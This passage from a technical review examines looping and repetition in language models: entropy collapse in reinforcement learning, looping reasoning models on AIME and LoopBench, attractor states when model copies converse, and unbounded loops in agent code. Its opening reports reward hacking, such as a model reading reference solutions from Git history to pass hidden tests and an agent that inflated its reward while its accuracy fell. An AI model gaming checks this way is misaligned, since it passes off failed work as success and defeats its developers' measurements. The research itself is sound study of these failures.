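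Cui and colleagues chose tasks with checkers to avoid reward hacking, where a model scores well without producing the intended result. Entropy also collapsed with PRIME, one of the algorithms they tried, which adds a learned reward for intermediate steps. This is weak evidence about purely learned rewards, because a checker still scored the final answers.

Programs that score a model's output can be exploited too. In another *EvoTrainer* run, a 9-billion-parameter model passed the hidden tests in 48.8% of attempts, partly by reading the reference solutions in the project's Git history, the record of changes to the code. With that history removed, the pass rate was 31.0%. Verma reports a search agent whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while its accuracy fell. The program that calculated the reward combined correctness with measures of search behaviour, which the agent could improve without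 answering better. Gao and colleagues measured the same divergence with learned reward models. A program that scores proxies for what the developer wants can be over-optimised much as a reward model can.

### Cause and recovery

An entropy curve alone doesn't show what caused a collapse. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites findings that entropy depends on how diverse the training data is, how many updates reuse the same rollouts, and the clipping threshold, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds numerical precision and how the training software converts the model's outputs between number formats. Two runs with the same reward and data can therefore have different entropy curves if their numerical precision differs.

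Accuracy curves from small validation sets are noisy, so a plateau or a dip of a few points may mean nothing. Verma's validation sets during training had about 36 questions each, which gives a margin of error of roughly 16 percentage points. One checkpoint scored 66.7% on such a set but 55.6% on 500 questions.

Branching a run and changing one thing gives much better evidence about cause. After the run with ever longer attempts, Chen and colleagues tested a reward that favoured short ones by multiplying the correctness reward by

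1 − 0.3 × (turns used / maximum turns).

In a branch that combined the multiplier with partial credit, the average attempt shrank from 36.5 turns to one, and the held-out score fell from 24.7% to zero by step 175. A control branch with partial credit but no multiplier ran for hundreds of steps without collapsing this way. Each branch ran only once, but the difference between them is large.

Going by the reported rewards, the policy collapsed onto the behaviour that earned the highest reward. By the end, single-turn attempts earned an average of 0.91 for correctness while solving nothing, presumably because most of the tests passed on the unedited code. If the limit was 100 turns, a complete solution that took 37 turns earned 1 × 0.89, less than the reward for stopping at once. On these figures, better exploration would only have led the policy to stop at once sooner in training.

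It is harder to establish whether a collapsed policy can recover. *RAGEN* describes recovery as unlikely after a gradient spike, but its runs lasted no more than 200 steps, which left at most about 110 steps after the spike to observe a recovery. Li and colleagues found cycles in which entropy and the probability of correct attempts recovered without intervention, while habits such as repeated sentences persisted.

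Tai and colleagues trained a research agent with up to 75 turns of tool use, and they expected narrowing to be especially harmful over so many turns. The arithmetic supports them. An agent that takes its habitual action with probability 0.9 at each turn does so on all 75 turns in about one attempt in 2,700, but at 0.99 it does so in 47% of attempts. They counted a lasting fall in entropy as a collapse only if the reward had also stopped rising. A policy that has finished learning also meets this criterion, so they resumed training from a checkpoint before the fall, with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. The agent continued to improve, which suggests that the plateau was not the limit of what it could learn. Part of the improvement may come from the final validation test, which allowed all 75 turns, while earlier stages of training had used smaller limits.

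The training run recovered, but the collapsed weights were discarded. Finding out whether those weights were trapped would require resuming training from them with the same new settings and comparing the two runs.

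## Experiments on reasoning models that repeat themselves

Language models got stuck repeating text before they were trained with reinforcement learning. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, trained only to predict web text, write 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens. They counted a continuation as stuck if it ended with at least three copies of the same phrase. This happened in 74% of continuations with greedy decoding, 29% with beam search and 0.2% with sampling from the full distribution, compared with 0.3% of texts written by people. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) reported a similar gap in the share of short word sequences that were repeats, which was 43% in greedy continuations and 0.5% in human text.

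A better search for probable text would not have helped, because the most probable long text is one that nobody would write. People avoid stating the obvious, so their writing regularly includes words to which a model assigns low probability. Holtzman and colleagues also found that a phrase became more probable each time it recurred.

*Learning to Break the Loop* measured this feedback in a model trained on Wikipedia articles. The researchers took 1,000 sentences from each of three sources, fed the model each sentence 100 times in a row, and recorded every token's probability in every copy. More than 90% of tokens were more probable in the second copy than in the first. The probabilities kept rising and then levelled off. Even strings of random words showed the effect, but probabilities rose faster for sentences that were more probable to begin with, which greedy decoding tends to produce.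 Only 0.02% of sentences in the training text repeat the one before, so the model had few examples of repetition to learn from. The researchers suspect that the model takes a shortcut by finding an earlier passage that matches its latest words and copying what came next.

By 2023 researchers had blamed looping on the training objective, the decoding method and the model's internal representations of tokens. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) argued that having so many explanations made the main cause hard to identify. Meanwhile, looping became less severe as models grew and their instruction data improved. It returned with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer.

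### Looping on competition mathematics

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token string at least 20 times.

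The rule is strict to avoid counting harmless repetition. When the researchers required only 10 tokens and 10 appearances, the rate for QwQ-32B, one of the larger models, rose from 4% to 49%. Nearly all the extra cases they inspected were harmless, such as a solution that kept using the same formula.

All nine models looped under greedy decoding. Several were made by distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate text written by a teacher model. Among Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the looping rate was 76% at 1.5 billion parameters, 49% at 7 billion and 37% at 32 billion. OpenThinker3-1.5B, the student mentioned in the first section, looped in 30% of its responses. The 7-billion-parameter version looped in 10%, and their teacher, QwQ-32B, in 4%. The pattern was the same on 198 graduate-level science questions.

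Models usually looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest third of the problems and 13% of its responses to the easiest third. The two Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easier problems. They often found the answer and then got stuck repeating that they would now present it, which can only happen on problems they can solve.

Higher temperatures removed most of the looping, but the students' responses remained much longer than the teacher's. Pipis and colleagues conclude that the students had learned something wrong. A student that had copied its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop as often as the teacher.

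### Handing the stuck text to the teacher

They also tested whether the teacher could continue from the point where the student got stuck. One AIME problem groups twelve letters into two-letter words, and the solver must find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. OpenThinker3-1.5B counted the pairings correctly, then got stuck endlessly restating that the letters of each word are in alphabetical order.

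The researchers cut the text just before the final loop and ran five greedy continuations from each model, since small numerical differences can make greedy runs diverge. All five of the student's continuations looped again. None of the teacher's did, although some missed a case and got the wrong answer. The researchers then sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and had GPT-5 check them for the insights the problem requires. One of the student's continuations contained such an insight, compared with 34 of the teacher's.

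In a second problem, the student had to count eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, reached a contradiction, and kept rederiving it. When the teacher continued the student's text from the first contradiction, it found the mistake every time. When it continued from a later point, where the student was repeating a line of sums such as "7 + 6 + 4 = 17", all its greedy continuations looped too. At temperature 0.7, 34 of the teacher's 50 samples still made progress, compared with 10 of the student's.

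As the Markov chain description implies, a context that is already repetitive can trap a model that handled the earlier part of it well. This evidence comes from only two problems and one pair of models, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

### When the useful step is hard to learn

Suppose that at some point in a proof, the teacher takes the correct next step with probability 0.7 and restates a known fact with probability 0.3. The correct step differs from problem to problem, and the student can't tell which of n possible steps the current problem needs. Pipis and colleagues prove that if restating has probability p in the training text and the n kinds of problem are equally common, the student that fits this text best gives

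- restating a probability of p;
- each of the n steps a probability of (1 − p)/n.

This happens because a student that can't use the context can only reproduce averages. Each particular step is correct in only one of n problems, while restating is an option in all of them.

With n = 2, each step has probability 0.35, which is higher than the 0.3 for restating, so greedy decoding picks one of the steps. With n = 5, each step has probability 0.14, so greedy decoding restates. The student is then in the same position as before and restates again. This happens whenever n exceeds (1 − p)/p, which is 2.3 here. The teacher, with the same 0.3 for restating, would never loop under greedy decoding.

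With the same numbers, raising the temperature makes the student repeat itself less but doesn't help it identify the correct step. At a temperature of 0.2, the student with n = 5 restates 90% of the time, so it stays stuck for about ten attempts on average. At temperature 1, it restates 30% of the time, as the teacher does, but takes the correct step only 14% of the time, compared with 70% for the teacher.

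To test this in a real network, the researchers trained transformers on a star-shaped maze. A start node leads to a hub, five paths lead out from the hub, and one of them ends at the goal. The prompt lists all the connections and names the start and the goal. In the training walks, each move goes towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. Along a path there is only one way forward, which the model can look up in the list. At the hub it has to pick the path that ends at the goal, and Bachmann and Nagarajan had shown that transformers trained on next-token prediction fail to learn this choice.

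Under greedy decoding, a model with 85 million parameters moved back and forth between the start and the hub. It reached the goal in 5.5% of mazes, whereas picking a path at random would have succeeded in 20%. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, which fixed a padding error in the original experiments. In a variant where the training walks sometimes explored wrong paths, sampling at temperature 1 raised the success rate to 72%, but the average walk was 67 nodes long, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

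With shorter paths, the same network learned the choice at the hub and almost never looped. When it was reduced from twelve layers to two, it looped again, returning from the hub to the start about 10 times per maze. With a single layer, it returned 53 times per maze. Limited capacity can therefore cause looping by itself, which would explain why the smaller AIME models looped more.

### Returning to the same mistake

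Looping also occurred in a maze with no hard choice. The researchers changed the training walks so that each walk picked one of the five paths at random and returned to the start only from a dead end. An ideal model would give each path a probability of 0.2 on every visit to the start. The trained model's probabilities differed slightly from 0.2, in much the same way on each visit, so greedy decoding kept choosing the same path. With greedy decoding, the model reached the goal in 44% of mazes, and the most visited path in a maze averaged about 12 visits.

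The model copying its own previous choice cannot explain all of the persistence. Some of it must come from the learned probabilities, because the second-ranked path, which greedy decoding never takes, also stayed the same between consecutive visits 60% of the time, compared with 80% for the top-ranked path. Sampling succeeded about 99% of the time at every positive temperature tested, and at temperature 1 the walks were as short as the training walks.

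Hard choices and persistent errors can together make a mistake more probable once the model has made it. In a maze with ten paths, the training walks took the correct path with probability 0.5 and four of the nine wrong ones with probability 0.125 each. After trying one of those four and coming back, the model can recognise it as a wrong path that training walks use, so its best estimate for that path is 0.125. It still can't distinguish the other nine, which share the remaining 0.875, or about 0.097 each. With greedy decoding, the model therefore picks the path that has just failed. Greedy decoding reached the goal in 15% of mazes, compared with 80% for sampling at temperature 1. Pipis and colleagues see a resemblance to the student that kept rederiving its contradiction, although nobody can list the available steps and their probabilities in a real chain of thought.

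### Why confidence grows inside a loop

In both AIME examples, the probability of the most likely next token rose towards 1 once the final loop began. In the mazes, the probability of jumping back from the hub rose towards 1 as visits accumulated only after the researchers replaced one training walk in a thousand with an endless loop between start and hub. Before that change, it stayed roughly constant or fell.

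Bayes' rule shows why so little is enough. An ordinary walk makes a lap from the start to the hub and back with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while an endless loop makes it with certainty. If a model has learned the mixture perfectly and is at the hub again after three laps, the chance that it is in an endless loop is 13%, and it should jump back to the start with probability 0.39. After six laps, the chance is 94% and the probability of jumping back is 0.96. A model that has seen a few pages of pure repetition in pretraining may be doing something similar, because once a text has repeated itself several times, more repetition is the best prediction.

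Adding loops made a model that already revisited paths do so much more often. At a temperature of 0.2, its average number of returns from the hub to the start rose from 6 to 34. The loops had no effect on a model that didn't already revisit paths.

### LoopBench

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a benchmark designed to provoke loops, with 100 items for each of seven tasks. Three tasks require hundreds of digits of a root or a quotient. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, path planning, and logic problems about who knows what. The paper distinguishes numerical loops, in which repeating digits continue for more than 500 tokens, from statement loops, in which the same sentences recur.

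The table gives some of their results. The open models ran at a temperature of 0.6 with a mild penalty on tokens they had already used, and the commercial models ran at their default settings.

| Model | Kind | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | distilled reasoning | 17% | 45% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | distilled reasoning | 19% | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | distilled reasoning | 14% | 36% |
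| QwQ-32B | reasoning | 24% | 6% |
| Qwen3-8B | reasoning | 19% | 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | reasoning | 22% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | reasoning | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B-base | base | 21% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | instruction-tuned | 25% | 1% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | commercial, thinking | 19% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | commercial, thinking | 5% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | commercial, thinking | 4% | 0.3% |

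Numerical loops occur in every kind of model, but statement loops occur mostly in reasoning models and are rare in the best commercial ones. Those commercial models date from 2025, so later ones may behave differently.

The rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, partly because some of the items are flawed. In one, the model must give the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so all 700 decimal places are zeros, and a model that writes them one per token counts as looping. In a path-planning item, the model must find a route through a four-dimensional grid that avoids every point whose coordinates add up to a multiple of 3. No such route exists, because each move changes the sum by one and the sum has to pass 3.

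In one of the published examples, Qwen3-32B works on a puzzle about twelve people who accuse or vouch for each other. It finds two consistent solutions, reasons that a puzzle like this should have only one, decides that it must have made a mistake, and repeats this until it reaches its length limit. The puzzle does have exactly two solutions, so the model had already found the complete answer. With the same settings, no model looped on more than 10% of the 2025 AIME problems or 7.5% of a set of 200 graduate-level questions.

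Raising the temperature generally helped more with statement loops than with numerical loops. As it rose from 0.1 to 1, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's statement loops fell from 61% to 4% and its numerical loops from 31% to 15%. But Phi-4-reasoning's numerical loops rose from 20% to 39%. The higher-temperature settings also left more candidate tokens available, so temperature alone may not explain these changes.

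### Before the words repeat

Duan and colleagues examined two of the models, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B, as they entered loops. Entropy dropped sharply towards zero when the repetition began. The internal activations for the same word in successive repetitions also became nearly identical, so each pass through the loop put the network in almost the same state as the last.

In statement loops, the text began repeating ideas before it repeated wording. The researchers averaged the network's activations over each sentence and grouped the sentences into 200 clusters. Shortly before a loop, the text began to cycle through the same few clusters, although every sentence was still worded differently. Many of these sentences expressed doubt ("Wait, maybe I misread the problem"). Counting repeated strings would miss this early repetition, which gives some advance warning of the loop, as a later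 section on detection discusses.

Words such as "But" and "Wait" were also unusually frequent just before a loop, and the model's attention to them was unusually high. Duan and colleagues think this drives statement loops, but their comparison of 50 looping responses with 50 others can't establish that. A model that can't make further progress on a problem will probably write "Wait" often and will probably loop, whether or not writing "Wait" leads to looping.

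Their account of why loops last is more convincing. Attention determines how much each earlier token influences the next one, and in these models it concentrates on the beginning of the text and the most recent stretch. This does no harm in normal writing, but once a 20-token sentence is repeating, the last 128 tokens contain six copies of it and nothing else, and the copies' share of the attention grows as the loop continues. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds some evidence that attention is a cause. Pushing attention back towards its normal pattern cut the loop rate by an average of 9.8 percentage points in five models, though many of those loops came from prompts designed to induce them.

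The two main studies describe the onset of loops differently. Pipis and colleagues report that the probabilities look fairly normal when a loop starts and sharpen as it continues, while Duan and colleagues see a sudden collapse. The difference may be one of scale. In the older copying experiments, probable sentences neared their maximum probability within a few copies, which would look instantaneous on a plot of thousands of tokens. A gradual rise would make loops easier to interrupt, because it leaves a short period in which escape is still easy.

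### The dispute over model size

Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less, but Duan and colleagues found no significant correlation between looping and model size, and concluded that looping comes from how models generate text, not from limited capacity.

The paper's own figures mostly support the opposing view, that larger models loop less. The combined rate for the distilled Qwen models falls from 62% to 56% to 50% as size increases, and it also falls at the other two temperature settings. The combined rate for the Qwen3 models looks roughly flat, at 29%, 27% and 31%, but statement loops fall from 10% to 4% as these models get larger, while numerical loops rise from 19% to 26%.

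AIME solutions rarely contain hundreds of digits, so the AIME study would have missed numerical loops almost entirely. The two studies roughly agree on repeated sentences. It is unclear why larger Qwen3 models produce more numerical loops. They may be more likely to write out the digits that the question asks for, some of which repeat in a correct answer.

### What reinforcement learning contributes

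The models that loop most in both studies are distilled models. They were trained to imitate text written by DeepSeek-R1, not rewarded for their own attempts, so reinforcement learning can't have directly caused their loops.

Only one pair of models isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. Phi-4-reasoning is a distilled model, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus is the same model after a light round of reinforcement learning. Under greedy decoding, they looped in 43% and 45% of AIME responses, respectively. On LoopBench at a temperature of 0.6, the figures were 41% and 42%. The light training evidently changed little, but this comparison doesn't show what the thousands of updates in a full run would do.

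Other comparisons suggest, though less clearly, that reinforcement learning is not the main cause. QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, looped in 4% of greedy AIME responses, while the distilled Qwen model of the same size looped in 37%, but the two also learned from different data. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) found loops in models trained by imitation alone. Three models were trained to assess stories, either by writing the review directly or by first writing out a reviewer's reasoning. The models that wrote reviews directly almost always finished. In the six runs with reasoning, 3,551 of the 4,007 failures contained loops, and about 96% of the loops occurred on three criteria that involve listing things. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced the loop rate from 14.5% to 4.5%.

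These models were all trained on text full of restating, doubting and starting again. Pipis and colleagues observe that several ordinary instruction-tuned models rarely loop, while their reasoning counterparts often do. They suggest that a chain of thought provides easy, circular steps that a student model produces when the useful step is too hard.

They argue that reinforcement learning could have the same effect because it resembles training a model on the best of several of its own attempts. The text the model learns from is again better than what it can reliably produce. They haven't tested this. The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues' agent runs, in which training reinforced repetition.

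## Experiments in which models talk to themselves or to each other

The loops in the previous section formed within one response, but a loop can also span many responses if a program feeds each output back to the model as its next input. The simplest version is the repeated paraphrasing mentioned earlier, which usually settled into a fixed wording or a short cycle under greedy decoding. With random sampling, one might expect the wording to keep changing, because a long sentence has thousands of possible paraphrases.

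Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds. The paraphrases soon began to alternate, with each new version resembling the one from two rounds earlier. GPT-4o-mini, for example, alternated between saying that a filibuster "serves as a safeguard" and that it "acts as a protection".

To measure this, they used the edit distance between two texts, which counts the characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, scaled so that 0 means identical. Their score is

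1 − average distance between each version and the one two rounds earlier.

The score was 0.60 for Llama3-70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A text that had stopped changing would also score 1, so the score alone doesn't prove alternation. Comparing every round with every other gives better evidence, because the odd-numbered versions formed one group and the even-numbered versions another.

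The model sees only the latest version in each round, so it can't be copying from earlier in its context, as it can in an ordinary text loop. Wang and colleagues attribute the cycle to reversibility. If B is a paraphrase of A, then A is also a paraphrase of B, and the instruction rules out only returning B unchanged. Over the rounds, going back from the new version to the previous one became about as easy for the model as going forward had been. When the prompt also showed the previous version and asked for something different from both, the cycle grew to three steps. Other reversible tasks also produced cycles, with scores of 0.87 for translating back and forth and 0.86 for polishing a paragraph.

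The cycles were hard to break. Switching among four prompts or four models didn't stop them. Raising the temperature made the versions differ more, but they still alternated until the text became nonsense. Requiring varied grammar in the prompt lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.67. In another test, the researchers altered 5% of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62.

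In each round, the program generated ten candidates and kept the most probable one, which cancels much of the randomness that a higher temperature adds. This may partly explain why the cycle persisted at higher temperatures. Keeping a random candidate instead weakened the cycle with little loss of meaning.

### The "spiritual bliss" state

When two models converse, each sees the whole exchange and can change the subject. Anthropic described the best-known experiment of this kind in the system card for its model Claude Opus 4, a report released with the model in 2025. Staff connected two copies of the model and gave them minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, the copies quickly turned to consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit,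 strings of emoji or messages of blank space. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared 96 times per transcript on average, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that it had not intentionally trained the model to do this. In the card, the figure of 90% or more is the share of conversations that discussed consciousness. Anthropic reported only that "most" conversations had spiritual endings, but later accounts often apply the 90% figure to those endings.

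When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they had not fallen silent or used emoji. Claude also entered the state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions in automated tests that gave it a specific task or role. One of these interactions began with plans for a criminal network on the dark web and ended with Buddhist vocabulary.

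Anthropic repeated the experiment on several generations of Claude for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (2026), again with 200 conversations of 30 turns per model. This time it counted conversations that ended in long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. Claude Opus 4.1 ended 32% of its conversations this way, and no model from the 4.5 generation onwards did so. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

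The newer models still got stuck, but in other ways. Sonnet 4.6 ended up exchanging single emoji in 66% of conversations and Opus 4.6 in 57%. With Mythos Preview, 55% of conversations ended in coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation wouldn't end. In one, the two copies wrote a sonnet together, agreed to stop, and then kept exchanging goodbyes and symbols. This series of results may end there, since the welfare chapter of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5 has no section on self-conversations.

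### Other models, other endings

In early 2026 a researcher in MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors, ran a similar experiment on models from many companies. Two copies of a model, each told "You are a helpful assistant", talked for 30 turns, starting from one of five open-ended prompts, such as "Feel free to pursue whatever you want." For each leading commercial model, the conversations ended in roughly the same way regardless of the prompt, but the endings differed between models.

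GPT-5.2 designed procedures and frameworks that nobody had asked for and revised them through numbered versions. Grok 4.1 Fast drifted into strings of loosely connected jargon. Claude Opus 4.5 got less stuck than the others. In one conversation, its copies discussed self-awareness, said goodbye, sent several empty messages, and then remarked that even the silence had become a routine.

This happened even when the prompt gave GPT-5.2 a concrete subject, climbing. The copies compared how gyms grade their routes, then began polishing a line that a climber could use to explain the grading to a stranger. They ended up sending "Grades are local" and "Different gym, different scale" back and forth.

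The researcher also tried to prevent GPT-5.2's usual ending with nine rules in the system prompt, which required natural conversation and banned protocols, version numbers, code and decision trees, among other things. The rules changed what the copies discussed, but the copies still turned it into a procedure. One conversation started with why busy days can feel alike. By turn 22, one copy was asking the other to pick two words from a menu so that it could recommend a ten-minute exercise, and the final message was a procedure for writing a paragraph. With the same rules and a prompt about climbing, three runs stayed on the subject but became fault analyses of how a climber loses a foothold.

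One reader noticed that the Opus 4.5 copies seemed to know immediately that they were talking to another AI, and suspected that a different system prompt had told them so. In one Opus 4.5 conversation, a copy announced that it had been a human facilitator all along. The reader thought a formatting label left over from training might have caused this. The researcher had seen such an announcement only once in the experiment and acknowledged not having run many seeds. There were only five conversations per model, so a chance ending could be mistaken for a typical one.

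The open prompts probably also favour talk of consciousness, because a model told to pursue whatever it wants has little to discuss except freedom, wants and itself. The prompts don't explain GPT-5.2's frameworks, though, so they can't account for the differences between models.

### Olmo at successive stages of training

The MATS researcher ran the same experiment on Olmo's intermediate versions, which are public, to see when in training the ending of its conversations appeared. Finished commercial models don't show this. The table combines versions of two 32-billion-parameter models, an ordinary chat model and a reasoning model. The researcher removed the reasoning model's chains of thought from its messages.

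| Stage of training | What the two copies wrote |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, step 1,000 | Identical lists of ways to help, with ever longer chains of postscripts |
| Supervised fine-tuning, step 6,000 | The same paragraphs word for word, in all five conversations |
| Direct preference optimisation | Programming tutorials, and a fantasy story whose plot moved forward |
| Reinforcement learning, steps 50 and 500 | Detailed discussion of physics, gene editing and deep-sea squid |
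| Reinforcement learning, step 2,300 | Near-silence in four of five conversations, such as "Just being. Together." |

The researcher describes the exact loops as two-turn cycles. In some, both copies sent the same text. In others, the copies repeated different messages. For example, one copy kept denying that it had personal desires, and the other kept thanking it for its understanding. The supervised fine-tuned chat model fell into such cycles between turns 2 and 11.

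Preference training clearly reduced exact repetition, and a reader who measured how compressible the transcripts were found the same. The later shift towards near-silence is less certain, because it appeared in four of only five conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%. The released models' conversations also ended in different ways. In some, the models were still developing a subject at turn 30, while in others they exchanged farewells that changed in wording but not in structure.

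### When different models meet

In one of the mixed conversations from the MATS experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast invented a colour called "synchroil" and wrote a covenant to honour it. Sonnet eventually pointed out that they were repeating themselves, but they still ended up exchanging symbols. It isn't possible to tell from one conversation which model led the other to that point.

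In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had seven models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one side supporting a proposal and the other opposing it. Each model debated a copy of itself, and most pairs of different models also debated each other. The researchers converted every message into an embedding and subtracted the average embedding for its topic, so that the remainder mostly reflected the model's manner rather than the subject.

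When copies of the same model debated each other, all the models started in about the same region and then each moved towards a different one. This also happened when both copies had a neutral role instead of opposing ones. Repeated runs of selected models returned to similar regions.

Ko and Geiping's separation scores, which ran from 1.50 to 4.08, are weaker evidence than they look. Each score is the average squared distance between a model's final messages and those of its nearest neighbour, divided by the spread of the model's own final messages. Ko and Geiping treat a score above 1 as separation. But the average distance includes the spread of both models' messages, so the score can't fall below 1, and two models with identical distributions would score 2. The plotted paths and the repeated runs are better evidence of separation.

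When two different models debated each other, their final messages were on average 23.6% closer together than the final messages the same two models wrote when each debated a copy of itself. The figure was 68.0% for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano but −1.3% for Grok 4.1 with Gemini Flash, so some pairs didn't converge.

To find out which model had moved, the researchers drew a line from model A's usual endpoint in debates with a copy of itself to model B's. A's pull is its position along this line after debating B, where 0 is level with A's usual endpoint and 1 is level with B's. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average pull, at 0.27, and all five of its partners moved further towards it than it moved towards them, although the difference with Qwen 3.5 was only 0.04. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest pull, at 0.67, but it appears in only one of the listed pairs.

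These pull figures overstate influence. Both the line and A's movement start from A's final message in the debate with its copy, so any chance oddity in that message counts as movement towards B. If two models had the same distribution of final messages and didn't influence each other, the average pull would still be about 0.5. A model whose messages vary more would also look more easily influenced. The 23.6% figure doesn't have this problem, because it would be close to zero without any influence.

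Influence showed most clearly in what the models wrote. Another language model rated every message for eight traits on a scale from 0 to 1. In debates with its copy, Claude Haiku scored 0.33 for commenting on the conversation itself, compared with 0.12 for Qwen 3.5, the next highest. Haiku's partners made more such comments when debating it than when debating their own copies. Haiku 4.5 appeared to have the same habit in Anthropic's self-conversations, where it made the conversation itself the main topic half the time. Flattery spread similarly from Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5.

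Each model also filled in a questionnaire about the proposal after every turn, and its opinions followed a different pattern. Copies without assigned sides settled at different positions but didn't become steadily more extreme. In mixed debates, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutrality, while Grok remained strongly in favour. Models seem to pick up their partner's way of talking more than its views.

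### Why each model has its own ending

Long exchanges between two assistants are unlike the conversations that models learn from in fine-tuning. The MATS researcher tentatively suggests that such exchanges therefore erode the fine-tuned behaviour and that the base model's tendency to repeat itself returns.

The Olmo versions support only part of this. The most repetitive ones came from supervised fine-tuning, the stage closest to the base model, but they repeated offers of help and statements about being an AI, which are typical of fine-tuning data rather than web text. The base model also can't explain why the endings changed during later training, since all versions of a model start from the same base. The checkpoint evidence therefore suggests that trained conversational style determines what each model ends up saying, while pretraining may supply much of the tendency to repeat it. It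 is unclear why Olmo's reinforcement learning, which rewarded things like correct answers to mathematics problems, would have led to near-silence.

A stylistic tendency that is slight in a single message can come to dominate a long conversation. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the bliss state to an image generator repeatedly copying its own picture until it becomes a caricature. In a conversation, each instance of the model would return a slightly stronger version of the other's warmth or interest in consciousness. Suppose a theme starts with a probability of 1% and each turn raises its odds by 30%. Its probability is 6% after seven turns and 96% after 30. If the odds rise by only 10% per turn, the probability after 30 turns is 15%. A modest change in training could therefore make an ending appear or disappear, as the bliss state did between generations of Claude.

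The endings may also reveal something like a preference, because no user is steering. When Anthropic showed Opus 4 transcripts of the bliss state, the model described them as positive and joyous and said that such conversations should continue, which gives this idea some support. One critic replied that calling a state joyous is different from steering towards it, and that Claude would probably describe many other states in the same way. Another commenter compared the models to a person who finishes a bowl of crisps without wanting to, since many small impulses can lead to an outcome that nobody would choose.

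Copies of Opus 4 that could end the conversation did so long before reaching the bliss state, which also counts against the idea that the models prefer it. This result suggests that the format causes many of the strange endings. The experiments usually require a reply at every turn, so two models must keep producing messages even when they have nothing left to say. Repeated farewells, single emoji and blank space are all plausible replies at that point.

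### How far this resembles work

These conversations lacked the new information and clear end point that a task normally provides. Anthropic observed that model copies in open-ended conversations sometimes invented a small task but dropped it within a few turns.

Having one copy of a model play the user did not stop the conversations from degenerating. When the MATS researcher tried this with Grok, the conversation began with a question about spreadsheets and ended with capitalised messages about fantasy football, a video game and beer. Two copies of Claude in the same arrangement exchanged hearts and goodbyes. The researcher also simulated a forum with prompts from Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, and Claude's posts again turned to consciousness after about 20 turns.

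Opus 4 reached the bliss state in 13% of automated tests, which were closer to real work because the model had a task or a role. But its partner was an auditor trying to provoke misbehaviour, and the two were still only conversing. The rate is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would reach this state when its tools return results from outside.

The paraphrase cycles may apply more directly to programs that have a model polish the same document repeatedly. Such a program runs the same closed loop as Wang and colleagues' experiment, and after the first few rounds it may only be switching between two versions.

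## Long-running agents: observed loops and what the theory predicts

An agent with tools depends on both a model and a program that calls the model, runs the tools it requests, feeds back the results and decides whether to continue. A loop can start in the model, in the program, or in how they interact.

### Loops that the program allows

Some agent programs set no limit on how often they repeat a step. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched for such programs in 6,549 public repositories of Python agents. It defines an infinite agentic loop as a path through a program that can repeatedly trigger model calls, tool calls or other costly actions without an effective limit.

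Their analyser reads the source code without running it. It builds a graph of which steps can lead to which, including the connections that agent frameworks create, and searches it for cycles. It then discards any cycle with a limit that covers the whole path. A cap on an inner agent's turns, for example, doesn't count if an outer loop can keep restarting that agent. This left 340 candidates in 264 projects. A language model filtered them down to 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 of these by hand, in 47 projects.

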